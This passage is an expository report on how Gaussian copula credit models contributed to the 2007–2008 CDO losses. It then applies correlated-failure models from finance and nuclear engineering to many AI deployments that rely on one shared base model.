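The first serious trouble came in May 2005. Some hedge funds had sold insurance on equity tranches and bought insurance on mezzanine tranches of the same index. They had used the Gaussian model to choose the proportions, so that they would roughly break even if companies' credit quality changed generally. On 5 May, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. This was bad news about two companies rather than the whole economy, so it mainly threatened the equity tranches. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that one large fund then began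 to close its positions and others followed. The price of insurance rose on equity tranches and fell on mezzanine tranches, so the funds lost on both positions. On some days, the standard models could not match market prices. The *Wall Street Journal* discussed the model's limitations on its front page that year, and Donnelly and Embrechts cite the article as proof that the model's faults were public knowledge.

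Meanwhile, the rating agencies were applying Gaussian models to CDOs whose pools consisted of tranches of other securities. Many were mezzanine tranches backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. The software that Standard & Poor's introduced in November 2001 assigned two such tranches a correlation of 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. MacKenzie and Spears found that the agencies had little data on these correlations and relied largely on judgement.

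The one-factor formula shows why a tranche is riskier in this respect than a company. A company's default depends partly on risks specific to it, but in a tranche of a large pool the borrowers' individual risks average out, leaving only the shared factor. Suppose there are a hundred mortgage pools like the one in the example, all with r = 0.3 and the same Z, the state of the national housing market. The mezzanine tranche of every pool loses everything when Z is below −1.72, which has a probability of 4.3%. The chance of losing more than half of these tranches is therefore also 4.3%. An analyst who treats them as ordinary loans, each with a 4.3% chance of default and a latent correlation of 0.3, will calculate that chance as 0.09%. Real mortgage pools differed by region and lender, so the dependence was weaker than this, but the example shows how little protection a second round of pooling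 can add.

Subprime defaults rose in 2007, and securities of this kind produced large losses. MacKenzie and Spears cite estimates of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

AIG had sold insurance on $527 billion of debt, mostly on tranches that ranked even above AAA. Only $78 billion of this covered CDOs with mixed pools, about half of whose assets were typically exposed to subprime mortgages. AIG's filings, which Donnelly and Embrechts tabulate, show how quickly its customers' demands for collateral grew:

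| Date | Collateral posted on all contracts | Share due to mixed-pool CDOs |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | $2.9 billion | 94% |
| 31 March 2008 | $8.2 billion | 93% |
| 30 June 2008 | $13.8 billion | 96% |
| 30 September 2008 | $32.8 billion | 96% |

On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to keep AIG from failing. Yet AIG's regulator reported that, as of March 2009, no default had caused a loss on the insured top tranches. The company had run short of cash because its contracts required it to hand over collateral when the tranches' market value or its own credit rating fell. A separate securities-lending programme drained more cash. A better copula would have improved the estimate of default risk, but AIG also needed to model its cash needs, and it did not model the risk from these collateral demands until 2007.

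### Competing explanations

The popular account blamed Li's formula for the crisis. Wired's 2009 article *The formula that killed Wall Street* described how the formula spread from bond investors to banks, rating agencies and regulators. Donnelly and Embrechts call it "totally preposterous" to blame one man or one model. But they consider the Gaussian copula a poor choice because its tail dependence coefficient, λ, is zero, and they argue that many companies would have avoided senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a t, Gumbel or Clayton copula.

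The table below compares this error with the alternatives. Each row changes one or two features of the example pool.

| Assumption | Chance that more than 20% of loans default |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, p = 5%, r = 0.1 | 0.37% |
| Higher correlation, r = 0.3 | 4.3% |
| t copula with four degrees of freedom, r = 0.1 | 5.4% |
| Higher default probability, p = 10% | 6.3% |
| Both p = 10% and r = 0.3, Gaussian | 14.6% |

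An error in the copula, the correlation or the default probability could alone have made the senior tranche look more than ten times safer than it was, so it's impossible to tell from the size of the losses which error was responsible.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that dividing a pool into tranches amplifies errors in judging the underlying loans. In the table, doubling p from 5% to 10% doubles the expected loss on the whole pool but makes a loss on the senior tranche 17 times as likely. Coval and colleagues conclude that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies had been extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

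The agencies had little basis for such confidence about subprime mortgages. Securities backed by these loans dated only from the 1990s, so their records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. David Ingram of the reinsurance broker Willis Re told a meeting of actuaries in November 2008 that the models had not accounted for the effect of different down payments, or for lenders moving beyond the best subprime borrowers to riskier ones (Insurance Journal, 2008). Donnelly and Embrechts add that many lenders sold their loans without keeping the riskiest part, and so had less reason to check who was borrowing.

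It is hard to tell from this one crisis whether the default probability or the correlation was wrong. If 15% of loans default, p may have been 15% all along, or it may have been 5% and the economy had an exceptionally bad year. A national fall in house prices is a single draw of Z, even if it affects millions of mortgages. Only data from several downturns could distinguish between these explanations.

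A comparison within the industry gives some evidence that zero tail dependence was not the main cause of the collapse. The derivatives departments of investment banks also used Gaussian copulas, mostly for pools of corporate debt. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that these departments lost around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The losses of $20 billion or more came from mortgage-based CDOs, where the model's inputs were much weaker. λ was zero in both cases, so λ alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because mortgages suffered a larger shock, and the derivatives departments adjusted their models to market prices and hedged their positions.

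The derivatives departments also had trouble with their models in 2007 and 2008, when insurance on the safest tranches became so expensive that no correlation could reproduce its price. The usual model assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes, so the pool could lose at most 60% even if every company in it defaulted. Modellers kept the Gaussian copula but let the recovery rate fall in bad economic conditions, which made the model fit on most days.

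Most practitioners did not believe in the model they were using. MacKenzie and Spears report the views of five modellers from before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Four were critical of the model, and the fifth, who came closest to defending it, acknowledged that it made too little allowance for extreme events. Five people are a small sample, but two of the critics had made important contributions to the model.

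Modellers kept using the Gaussian copula partly because of how banks paid their traders. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this if they trusted the valuation and considered the position properly hedged, and they judged both by the model that everyone else used. A modeller with a better method would have had to report losses, perhaps for years, until the rest of the market adopted it.

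Incentives had a more direct effect on ratings. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks designed CDOs to pass the agencies' tests, and could check their designs with software downloaded from the agencies. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. Because a high yield usually means that the market considers a security risky, these programs were likely to select securities whose risk the rating models underestimated. Even if an agency's risk estimates had been right on average across all mortgages, they would have been too low for the pools that banks built.

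Staudt also blames the assumptions and simplifications rather than the mathematics. The record supports a version of that view. Thin data, careless lending and deliberate selection explain the largest losses better than zero tail dependence does, although the Gaussian copula made the resulting senior tranches look even safer.

### From loans to AI deployments

The one-factor formula and its amplification of errors apply to any large group of yes-or-no failures with a shared cause, including failures of AI deployments. A reinsurer that agrees to pay only after 20% of insured deployments have failed is like a senior investor, and its chance of paying depends just as steeply on p and r. A portfolio of such contracts would be poorly diversified if all the deployments used the same base model, as the repackaged mortgage tranches were.

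The selection problem could also recur. If an insurer offers a discount to any firm with two AI suppliers, firms will tend to choose the cheapest qualifying pair, even if both suppliers use the same base model. The insurer's estimate of r might then be right for firms in general but too low for those that claim the discount.

AI deployments lack the data that lenders had. Li could cite a Moody's study of corporate defaults from 1920 to 1996, and bond prices that changed daily. Nobody trades standard tranches of AI failures, so there can be no correlation smile in their prices to show that a dependence model is wrong. AI deployments have only brief records of models that developers keep replacing. They are therefore more like subprime mortgages, which had a short history and changing borrowers, than corporate bonds.

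Failures of AI deployments also differ from loan defaults. Many of an assistant's wrong answers are easier to overlook than a missed payment. The shared factor in the Gaussian model varies smoothly, like an economy, but a defective update either reaches a deployment or doesn't. A developer can also sometimes repair all its deployments at once, which a lender can't do for its borrowers.

Researchers can also test AI systems for joint failures by giving a hundred deployments the same difficult input and counting how many fail. Banks could not put their borrowers through a recession to see how many would default together. The AI tests can replace some of the missing history, though only for the inputs that someone thinks to try.

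## Probability models for many deployments of one base model

A reinsurer that covers the thousand assistants needs to know how likely it is that 500 or 900 of them will fail in the same month. The one-factor Gaussian model gives one estimate. Other models in the same large family can match its failure probabilities for every pair of assistants, yet give estimates for the whole pool that differ from its estimate by a factor of more than a thousand.

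### A shared failure probability

Suppose nothing known in advance distinguishes one assistant from another, so that any two, or any ten, are as likely to fail together as any other two or ten. Statisticians call such a group exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the group could grow without limit, its failures would behave as if they arose in two steps. First, a failure probability Q, shared by all the assistants that month, is drawn at random. Each assistant then fails with probability Q, independently of the others.

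The dependence between the assistants therefore comes entirely from the distribution of Q. If Q is 1% every month, the assistants are independent. If Q is usually 0.9% but occasionally close to 100%, almost all of them fail together in those months.

Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022), in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, set out the formulas for a pool of credit card holders. For n assistants, the number of failures K has the distribution

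P(K = k) = C(n, k) · E[Q^k (1 − Q)^(n−k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k assistants from n, and E is the average over the distribution of Q. The chance that k particular assistants all fail is E[Q^k]. So p = E[Q], p₁₂ = E[Q²], and the event correlation is

ρ = Var(Q) / (p(1 − p)).

The average of Q³ is the chance that three particular assistants all fail, and the average of Q^1000 is the all-fail rate β for the pool. Data on pairs determine only the mean and variance of Q. As with loans, the share of a large pool that fails in a month is almost exactly that month's Q, so the chance of a near-total failure depends on how likely Q is to be close to 1.

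In the one-factor Gaussian model, Q is the conditional probability p(Z). Comparing this model with others means comparing the shapes of their distributions of Q.

De Finetti's theorem has an exception for groups of fixed size. If exactly 10 of the 1,000 assistants failed every month, with the 10 chosen at random, the group would be exchangeable but no Q could produce that pattern. The event correlation would be −1/999, which is too weak to matter much here. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) gives a formula that makes this the lowest possible value for this pool. Differences in prompts, tools and model versions are a more serious limitation, because they make exchangeability at best a reasonable assumption within groups of similar assistants.

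### The common-shock model

Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a model of simultaneous failure in 1967. Each component of a system fails when its own random clock runs out or when a clock shared by all the components runs out, whichever happens first. Two components therefore have a positive probability of failing at exactly the same moment. *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (2016) gives two reasons for wanting this property: members of a family can die in the same road or air accident, and 24 railway firms once became insolvent together.

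For the assistants, a version with monthly probabilities is enough. With probability π, a common shock makes all of them fail. In any other month, each fails independently with probability a. Then

p = π + (1 − π)a and p₁₂ = π + (1 − π)a².

Q has only two possible values here, 1 with probability π and a with probability 1 − π, so its variance is π(1 − π)(1 − a)². The chance that an assistant does not fail is 1 − p = (1 − π)(1 − a). Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) and simplifying gives

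ρ = π(1 − p) / (p(1 − π)),

which is close to π/p when failures are rare. The chance that all n assistants fail is

β = π + (1 − π)aⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, so β falls towards π and stays there. Adding more deployments does not dilute the shock.

In the central example, p is 1% and π is 0.1%, so a shock occurs on average once in 83 years. The other failures have probability a = 0.009/0.999 = 0.901%. Two given assistants both fail in 0.108% of months, and the event correlation is 0.099. For the pool of 1,000, β is 0.1%, because the chance that all the assistants fail independently is negligible.

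The correlation between two components' lifetimes differs from the event correlation. *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) gives the lifetime correlation as λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₀ is the rate of the shared clock and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of the individual clocks (these λs are not tail dependence coefficients). For two assistants it would be about 0.05, half the event correlation. An analyst using a correlation from the reliability literature should check which of the two it is.

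### The common-cause fraction in nuclear engineering

Backup pumps and generators at nuclear power stations are of little use if they fail together with the main ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes several models of such common-cause failures. The simplest, the beta factor model, divides a component's failure probability into two parts, one for failures of that component alone and one for failures of every component in the group. The beta factor is the fraction in the second part. It is unrelated to the all-fail rate β, so "common-cause fraction" is a less confusing name for it here.

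For the assistants, the common-cause fraction π/p is 10%, almost equal to the event correlation of 0.099. An engineer could therefore read a correlation of 0.1 as meaning that one failure in ten could come from an event that disables every system. This interpretation is correct only if the common-shock model is correct.

According to the handbook, US plants have mostly replaced the beta factor model because it ignores events that disable only part of a group, though it can still be useful when data are limited. The NRC uses the alpha factor model, which estimates the share of failure events that involve exactly k components by counting past events. Over 1,000 months, the assistants would have about 9,000 separate failures and one shock that disables all 1,000. The shock would be one of about 9,001 events but account for about 10% of all failures. An incident register with one line per event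 would make it look negligible.

### Models that agree about every pair

Four models can all have p = 1% and p₁₂ = 0.108%, and so the same event correlation:

- The common-shock model has π = 0.1%, as above.
- The one-factor Gaussian model needs a latent correlation of r = 0.454. At this value, two correlated normal variables both fall below Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326 with probability 0.108%.
- The Clayton model places joint failures in the tail where its λ is positive. The chance that m given assistants all fail is (m·p^(−θ) − m + 1)^(−1/θ). Setting this to 0.108% for m = 2 gives θ = 0.223 and a λ of 0.045.
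- The beta model gives Q a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 1/11 and 9. Doria and colleagues and Fontana and colleagues both use beta distributions for loan defaults.

The Clayton model also has a Q. *A systemic shock model for too big to fail financial institutions* (Mulinacci, 2017) explains that one can build copulas of this family from a random mixing variable. For the Clayton copula, this variable V follows a gamma distribution with shape 1/θ, and Q = exp(−V(p^(−θ) − 1)). Many assistants fail in a month when V is small.

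In all four models, an average of 10 assistants fail each month, with a standard deviation of 31.5. That is ten times the standard deviation for independent assistants. The chances of large joint failures are:

| Model | At least 100 fail | At least 500 fail | At least 900 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Gaussian | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6 in 10 million |
| Clayton | 2.2% | 0.02% | 6 in 100 million |
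| Beta | 2.6% | 0.005% | 2 in 100 billion |

A month in which at least 900 assistants fail occurs once in 83 years under the common-shock model, about once in 140,000 years under the Gaussian model, and less than once in a million years under the Clayton model. Months with at least 100 failures, however, are about twenty times as common under the Gaussian and Clayton models as under the common-shock model. The common-shock model gives the higher probability only when the threshold is above a little over a third of the pool.

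When one assistant fails, the average share of the others that fail in the same month is p₁₂/p, or 10.8%, in every model. Under the common-shock model, this average combines a 10% chance that all the others failed with a 90% chance that about 0.9% of them did. In the other three models, it comes from many months in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the pool fails. Pairwise data determine the average but don't show how the share varies around it.

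The same reasoning explains why the Clayton model's positive λ adds little to the probability of near-total failure. As failures become rarer, an average of 4.5% of the other assistants still fail when one does. That average could come from a small share of the pool failing each time or from the whole pool failing 4.5% of the time. The Gaussian model has a λ of zero, yet it makes near-total failure ten times as likely as the Clayton model does. Near-total failure is likely when there is a lump of probability at or near Q = 1, which a positive λ does not guarantee.

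Doria and colleagues cite a standard textbook for the view that, once the mean and variance of Q are known, the exact shape of its distribution seems to matter only beyond the 99th percentile of the number of failures. This holds for the smooth distributions, which put the 99th percentile between 150 and 165 assistants, but the common-shock model puts it at 17. A regulator who looked only at that percentile would judge the common-shock pool to be by far the safest, even though it has the greatest risk of near-total failure.

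### Why pairwise data cannot identify the all-fail rate

Pairwise data do not determine how often all systems fail together, even when there are only three systems. Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently, and C fails if and only if exactly one of them fails. Then C also fails half the time, and any two of the three systems are independent, with a 1/4 chance of failing together. But all three never fail together, because C works whenever A and B both fail.

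Suppose instead that C fails exactly when A and B both fail or both work. Again each system fails half the time, and any two fail together with probability 1/4, but all three now fail together in a quarter of cases. The two arrangements have the same marginal probabilities, event correlations and latent correlations, but β is 0 in the first and 25% in the second.

Chen (2026) uses these two distributions in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to prove that, for three or more systems, no statistic calculated from the pairwise figures determines the all-fail rate. Chen presents this as a classical fact about yes-or-no variables and applies it to the practice of choosing combinations of language models by their average error correlation.

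The ambiguity is just as large for rare failures. For three assistants with p = 1% and p₁₂ = 0.108%, β can be anything from 0 to 0.108%.

Fontana and colleagues show how to find the limits for larger pools. They prove that every exchangeable model with a given p and ρ is a mixture of simple models in which the number of failures has at most three possible values. To find the extremes, one need only search the simple models. Applied to the thousand assistants, this gives two very different possibilities:

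- No assistant fails in 90.8% of months, and exactly 109 fail in the other 9.2%, with a new random selection each time. More than 109 never fail together.
- Exactly 9 assistants fail in most months, and all 1,000 fail in one month in 991.

Both models have p = 1% and ρ = 0.099. With these values, the probability that at least 900 deployments fail is at most 0.125%, and the common-shock model comes close to that maximum, at 0.1%. For at least 500 failures, the maximum is 0.41%, and the common-shock model is well below it.

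The example of 109 failures is artificial, and knowing how the systems work would rule it out. But the range is still wide in more ordinary cases. For 100 borrowers with a default probability of 1.7% and an event correlation of 1/6, Fontana and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of the number of defaults could be anywhere from 2 to 55. Under their beta model, it was 29.

The error from using the wrong model grows with the size of the pool. Chen proves this for a Gaussian model that gives the same failure probabilities as the common-shock model for every pair of systems. As the pool grows, the common-shock all-fail rate falls only to π, while the Gaussian rate falls to zero because the Gaussian model gives each system some chance of working even in a severe month. For the thousand assistants, the Gaussian all-fail rate is about 1 in 100 billion. The rate also falls under the Clayton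 model, where three given assistants all fail in 0.025% of months and ten in 0.0002%, compared with 0.1% in both cases under the common-shock model.

Chen also compared the Clayton and common-shock models in a simulation. In each case, a Gaussian model predicted the all-fail rate from the pairwise correlation alone. With 53 systems and a Clayton λ of 0.71, the true rate was 4.0 times the prediction. With a λ of 0.84, it was only 2.6 times the prediction, because stronger tail dependence also raised the pairwise correlation and therefore the Gaussian prediction. With a common shock of probability 5%, the true rate was more than 10 million times the prediction. Chen concludes that the underestimate is caused by a common mode of failure rather than by tail dependence as such.

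Chen's proof supports the conclusion about common shocks, but not the paper's broader claim that any positive tail dependence makes the gap grow with the pool. In the example of the thousand assistants, the Clayton model has a positive λ, yet its all-fail rate is about 3 in a million billion, far below the Gaussian rate. Chen also measured all-fail rates on sets of benchmark questions, and a Gaussian model underestimated them by much smaller factors than in this simulation.

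### Partial shocks

Few real shocks would disable every deployment. Some firms delay updates, and others filter the input that triggers a flaw. Let s be the chance that an assistant fails in a month with a shock. Then Q equals s with probability π and a otherwise, and

p = πs + (1 − π)a,

ρ = π(s − p)² / ((1 − π)p(1 − p)).

Many combinations of π and s give the same pairwise figures. All three rows below have p = 1% and ρ = 0.099.

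| Share that fails in a shock (s) | Chance of a shock each month (π) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 83 years |
| 50% | 0.41% | 20 years |
| 20% | 2.6% | 3 years |

An insurer that can survive losing a fifth of the pool but not all of it would care a great deal which row is correct.

The all-fail rate is also a poor measure for large pools, because a few survivors can bring it close to zero while barely reducing the reinsurer's losses. If each of 1,000 assistants has a 1% chance of escaping a shock, at least 900 will fail in practically every shock, but all 1,000 will fail in only 0.004% of shocks. For a pool of this size, the chance that at least 90% fail is more useful. The all-fail rate suits small groups, such as the three or four models that a firm uses to check each other.

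Reliability engineers call the partial version the binomial failure rate model, and they often add a separate "lethal" shock that disables every component. Kelly and Hemphill tested several estimation methods on simulated failure records as sparse as those of real nuclear plants. The binomial failure rate estimators performed best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but they could underestimate the risk when the failures did not follow the model. An AI developer whose past incidents each affected about a fifth of its customers could make the same mistake by fitting s = 20%, which would effectively rule out an update that affects everyone.

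### Providers, models and versions

*The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) describes the most general model of this kind, with an independent shock for every non-empty subset of components. A thousand assistants have 2^1000 − 1 such subsets, so a modeller has to choose the ones whose members actually have something in common. The NRC groups power station components that are similar in function, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI deployments, the natural groups are the customers of one provider, the users of one model and the users of one version.

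Suppose one provider serves all 1,000 assistants through two models, each in two versions, with 250 assistants on each version. Each month, a shock hits the whole provider with probability 0.02%, each model with probability 0.03%, and each version with probability 0.05%. A shock disables every assistant in its group. Independent failures make up the rest of the 1% failure probability. The formula for ρ still applies to any pair of assistants, with π as the chance of a shock that hits both.

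| What two assistants share | Chance of a shock to both | Event correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | 0.10% | 0.099 |
| The same model, in different versions | 0.05% | 0.050 |
| Only the provider | 0.02% | 0.020 |

At least 250 assistants fail together in 0.28% of months, at least 500 in 0.08%, and at least 900 in 0.02%. If all 1,000 used the same version, each of these figures would be 0.1%. When the assistants are split between versions and models, at least a quarter of them fail together more often, but nearly all of them fail together less often.

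The average event correlation over all pairs is 0.047. Using this average in the basic common-shock model gives a 0.05% chance for each size of failure, which is more than twice the true chance of losing at least 900 assistants but less than a fifth of the true chance of losing at least 250.

A second provider would remove the remaining correlation only if no single event could affect both providers. The probability model needs an additional shock, common to both groups, to represent a jailbreak that works on both models or the failure of a cloud region that both companies rent. Nuclear engineers face the same kind of problem with causes that affect several reactors on one site, and the NRC has recommended more research on how to model them.

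### Contagion

In the common-shock model, one assistant's failure never causes another's. Mulinacci relaxes this assumption for large banks by linking each bank's individual failure to the arrival of the shock that brings down the whole system. In the paper's mechanical example, several machines depend on a central one. If one of the dependent machines breaks down, it can damage the central machine, which then stops all the others.

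Suppose that one in 10,000 of the assistants' separate failures spreads to the whole pool, perhaps because the failed assistant corrupts a shared database. With about 9 separate failures a month, this adds 0.09 percentage points to the monthly chance of total failure, nearly doubling it. In a pool of 10,000 assistants, it would add 0.9 points. The chance of contagion rises with the size of the pool because each assistant is another place where it can start, whereas the chance of a defective update does not depend on the number of customers.

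Failures can also stop spreading before they reach every deployment. If each failure causes m further failures on average, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures in total. That is 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. Simulations of agent groups provide some measurements of this spread.

Monthly counts may not be enough to distinguish contagion from a common cause. Suppose an urn holds 1 red ball and 99 white ones, and a ball is drawn for each assistant in turn, with red meaning failure. Each ball is returned along with 11 more of the same colour. This is contagion, because a failure on the first draw raises the next assistant's chance of failing from 1% to 12/111, or 10.8%. Yet the number of failures has exactly the same distribution as in the beta model, where the assistants never influence each other. An investigator could not tell the two models apart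 from any number of monthly totals, and would have to rely on the order of events.

### The data that each parameter requires

The probability of a common shock is the hardest parameter to estimate. With π = 0.1%, a five-year record of the thousand assistants has a 94% chance of containing no shock. The failures in such a record would be independent, with a marginal probability of 0.9%, so an analyst with perfect data on every assistant could still find no sign of the dependence that matters most.

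Sixty months without a shock rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of π above 4.9%. Ruling out values above 0.1% would take about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a shock. Under the Gaussian model, there is about a 70% chance that at least one month in five years would have 100 or more failures, if the shared factor is independent from month to month. A record without medium-sized clusters is therefore some evidence against smooth dependence but almost none against a rare common shock.

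| Parameter | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Marginal failure probability, p | Incident counts from many deployments, with one definition of failure |
| Shock probability, π | Decades of records, or the histories of many comparable models and updates |
| Share that fails in a shock, s | The number of deployments exposed in each incident, including those that kept working |
| Separate π for providers, models and versions | A dated register of which version each deployment used, and the cause of each incident |
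| Strength of contagion, m | Times of failures, and logs of the connections between systems |

Nuclear engineers have been collecting such data for much longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses the most recent 15 years of failure reports from US plants, to include enough events while still reflecting current performance. But EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, warns that prior assumptions dominate many of the parameters for specific causes because the failure data are sparse. It also warns that extrapolating from small groups of components to larger ones adds uncertainty. Estimating the risk to 1,000 assistants from an incident that affected 20 of them would require a much larger extrapolation.

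Pooling the records of many models and providers would provide enough data sooner. A hundred independently developed models would provide 3,000 model-months in two and a half years. But pooling works only if π is about the same for all the models and they do not share shocks, such as an outage at a common cloud provider. New release procedures could also change π before there were enough data.

An analyst who can't wait can report a range instead of a single figure. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) does this for loan defaults, which are also too rare to reveal the correct model, by deriving upper and lower bounds on portfolio risk. The analyst could also choose a starting value for π by expert judgement and revise it over time, as Perrier proposes for extreme failures, but the early revisions would be small because most months contain no shock.

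Tests on a shared input can estimate s much sooner. If 700 of 1,000 deployments fail on the same malicious message, s is about 70% for that message. The test can't measure how often someone will send such a message to all of them at once. Estimating that frequency requires records of attacks, defective updates and outages, including those the provider stopped before any customer noticed.

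## When sharing a model raises the risk of a catastrophe

A firm that picks the most reliable base model lowers its own chance of failure, but if its competitors pick the same one, the chance that they all fail together can rise. Economists first studied this conflict in banking, where each bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money across many kinds of assets.

### Safer banks and a riskier system

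*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes it more likely that banks fail together in a systemic crisis.

Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset's yearly loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's, and a bank fails if it loses more than 90. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 10% and both fail with probability 1%. If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it fails only when the two assets' losses add up to more than 180, which happens with probability 2%. Each bank is then five times less likely to fail, but because their portfolios are identical, they always fail together, so the probability that both fail doubles to 2%.

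Keeping the banks' assets separate is better only if a double failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single failure. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs C, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01C with separate assets and 0.02C with identical portfolios.

The banks can also diversify partially. If one holds the assets in a 60:40 mix and the other in a 40:60 mix, each bank's probability of failure rises only from 2% to 2.08%, while the probability that both fail falls from 2% to 1.67%. Wagner shows more generally that full diversification is no longer desirable once crises carry extra costs, and that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

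*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a conflict between the interests of individual banks and those of their regulator. Each bank wants the portfolio that minimises its own risk, and the banks that calculate it correctly end up holding much the same one. A regulator who wants to avoid many failures at once would prefer the portfolios to differ, even though that makes each bank slightly less safe.

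Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) dispute this conclusion in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* They agree that joint default is more likely when banks diversify, but argue that banks in practice judge diversification with a measure such as value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank stays below with a given probability, say 99%. They find that when banks use VaR, diversification reduces both individual and systemic risk. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In the example above, the two banks' combined loss is the same in every arrangement, and only the number of banks that fail changes.

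For AI deployments, the best available base model plays the role that a diversified portfolio plays for banks. A firm that switches to it may halve its own probability of failure but also join a large group that fails together. The firm usually can't split its exposure 60:40 as a bank can, because most assistants run on one model at a time.

### Losses when one base model is in distress

VaR describes one institution in isolation. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, proposed a conditional version that connects an institution to the whole financial system. If Xᵢ is the loss of institution i and Xⱼ is the loss of the system, CoVaR at level q is the number that satisfies

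P(Xⱼ ≤ CoVaR | C(Xᵢ)) = q,

where C(Xᵢ) is a chosen event, usually that institution i is in distress. ΔCoVaR is the CoVaR when i's loss equals its own VaR, minus the CoVaR when i's loss is at its median. If the losses are jointly normal with correlation r, and the system's losses have standard deviation σⱼ, then

ΔCoVaR = Φ⁻¹(q) · σⱼ · r.

When the losses are normal, it reflects the dependence between i and the system only through their ordinary correlation, but it can reflect more when the losses are not normal.

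To apply the idea to AI, let i be a base model and let the system be all the firms that use AI, on any model. Suppose the thousand assistants follow the common-shock model, with a 0.1% monthly chance of a shock that disables them all, and each failure costs $10,000. The 99% VaR of their combined loss is 17 failures, or $170,000, because the shock is too rare to affect it. The loss is $10 million in a month with the shock, and the 99% VaR is $170,000 in a month without it, so the base model's distress adds $9.83 million.

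This figure does not measure how likely the distress is. It would be the same if the shock came once in 800 years instead of once in 83, so an insurer would also need π.

The definition of distress also matters. Adrian and Brunnermeier choose an event that is equally likely for every institution, because a fixed loss would be more extreme for a cautious bank and make it look more dangerous. Defining distress as a six-hour outage could distort comparisons of base models in the same way, since such an outage might be routine for one provider and happen once a decade for another. An analyst can avoid this by using each model's own worst 1% of months. For the thousand assistants, about a tenth of those months would include the shock, which is enough to put the 99% CoVaR at $10 million.

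The shock is certain to make any given assistant fail, but when one assistant fails, there is only a 10% chance that a shock caused it. A firm can therefore be completely exposed to its base model even though its own failure is weak evidence that other firms' assistants are failing too.

ΔCoVaR suits this problem because, if a large institution splits into identical clones, each clone has the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that such institutions can be "systemic as a herd" because a common factor puts them all in distress at once, even though none is large enough to cause a crisis alone. A regulator who watched only the largest users of AI would miss the risk from a thousand small firms that share one model.

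Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that ΔCoVaR measures tail dependence, not causation. It would be high for a base model whose customers all had trouble in the same month because of a new tax rule. They also advise against using it as an explicit regulatory target. Ojea-Ferreiro (2025), in *A Market-Based Approach to Reverse Stress Testing the Financial System*, adds that measures comparing two variables at a time can give only a partial view of a densely connected system. His alternative searches equally probable joint events for the one with the worst outcome. For AI, that might be a moderate slowdown at two providers that back each other up, rather than a complete outage at one.

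Limited data is a more immediate obstacle. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from the weekly share returns of 1,823 financial institutions between 1971 and 2013. They excluded any institution with less than 260 weeks of returns, and few base models stay in service that long.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a model can also do harm even when no system fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters' errors are independent. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

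The theorem needs two conditions besides some technical ones. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second then benefits from using its own independent ranking. The second condition is that a firm does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is less likely to hire the best candidate.

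Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both used recruiters. The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own recruiter, by the first condition.
2. Raise the algorithm's accuracy until the second firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms now use the algorithm, each earns exactly what it would earn by using a recruiter against a competitor with the algorithm.
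3. By the second condition, that is less than it would earn by using a recruiter against a competitor with a recruiter.
4. Raise the accuracy very slightly more. Both firms now strictly prefer the algorithm, and both still earn less than they would with two recruiters.

The Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, always satisfies both conditions. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Take three candidates worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm, and let the factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.174 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

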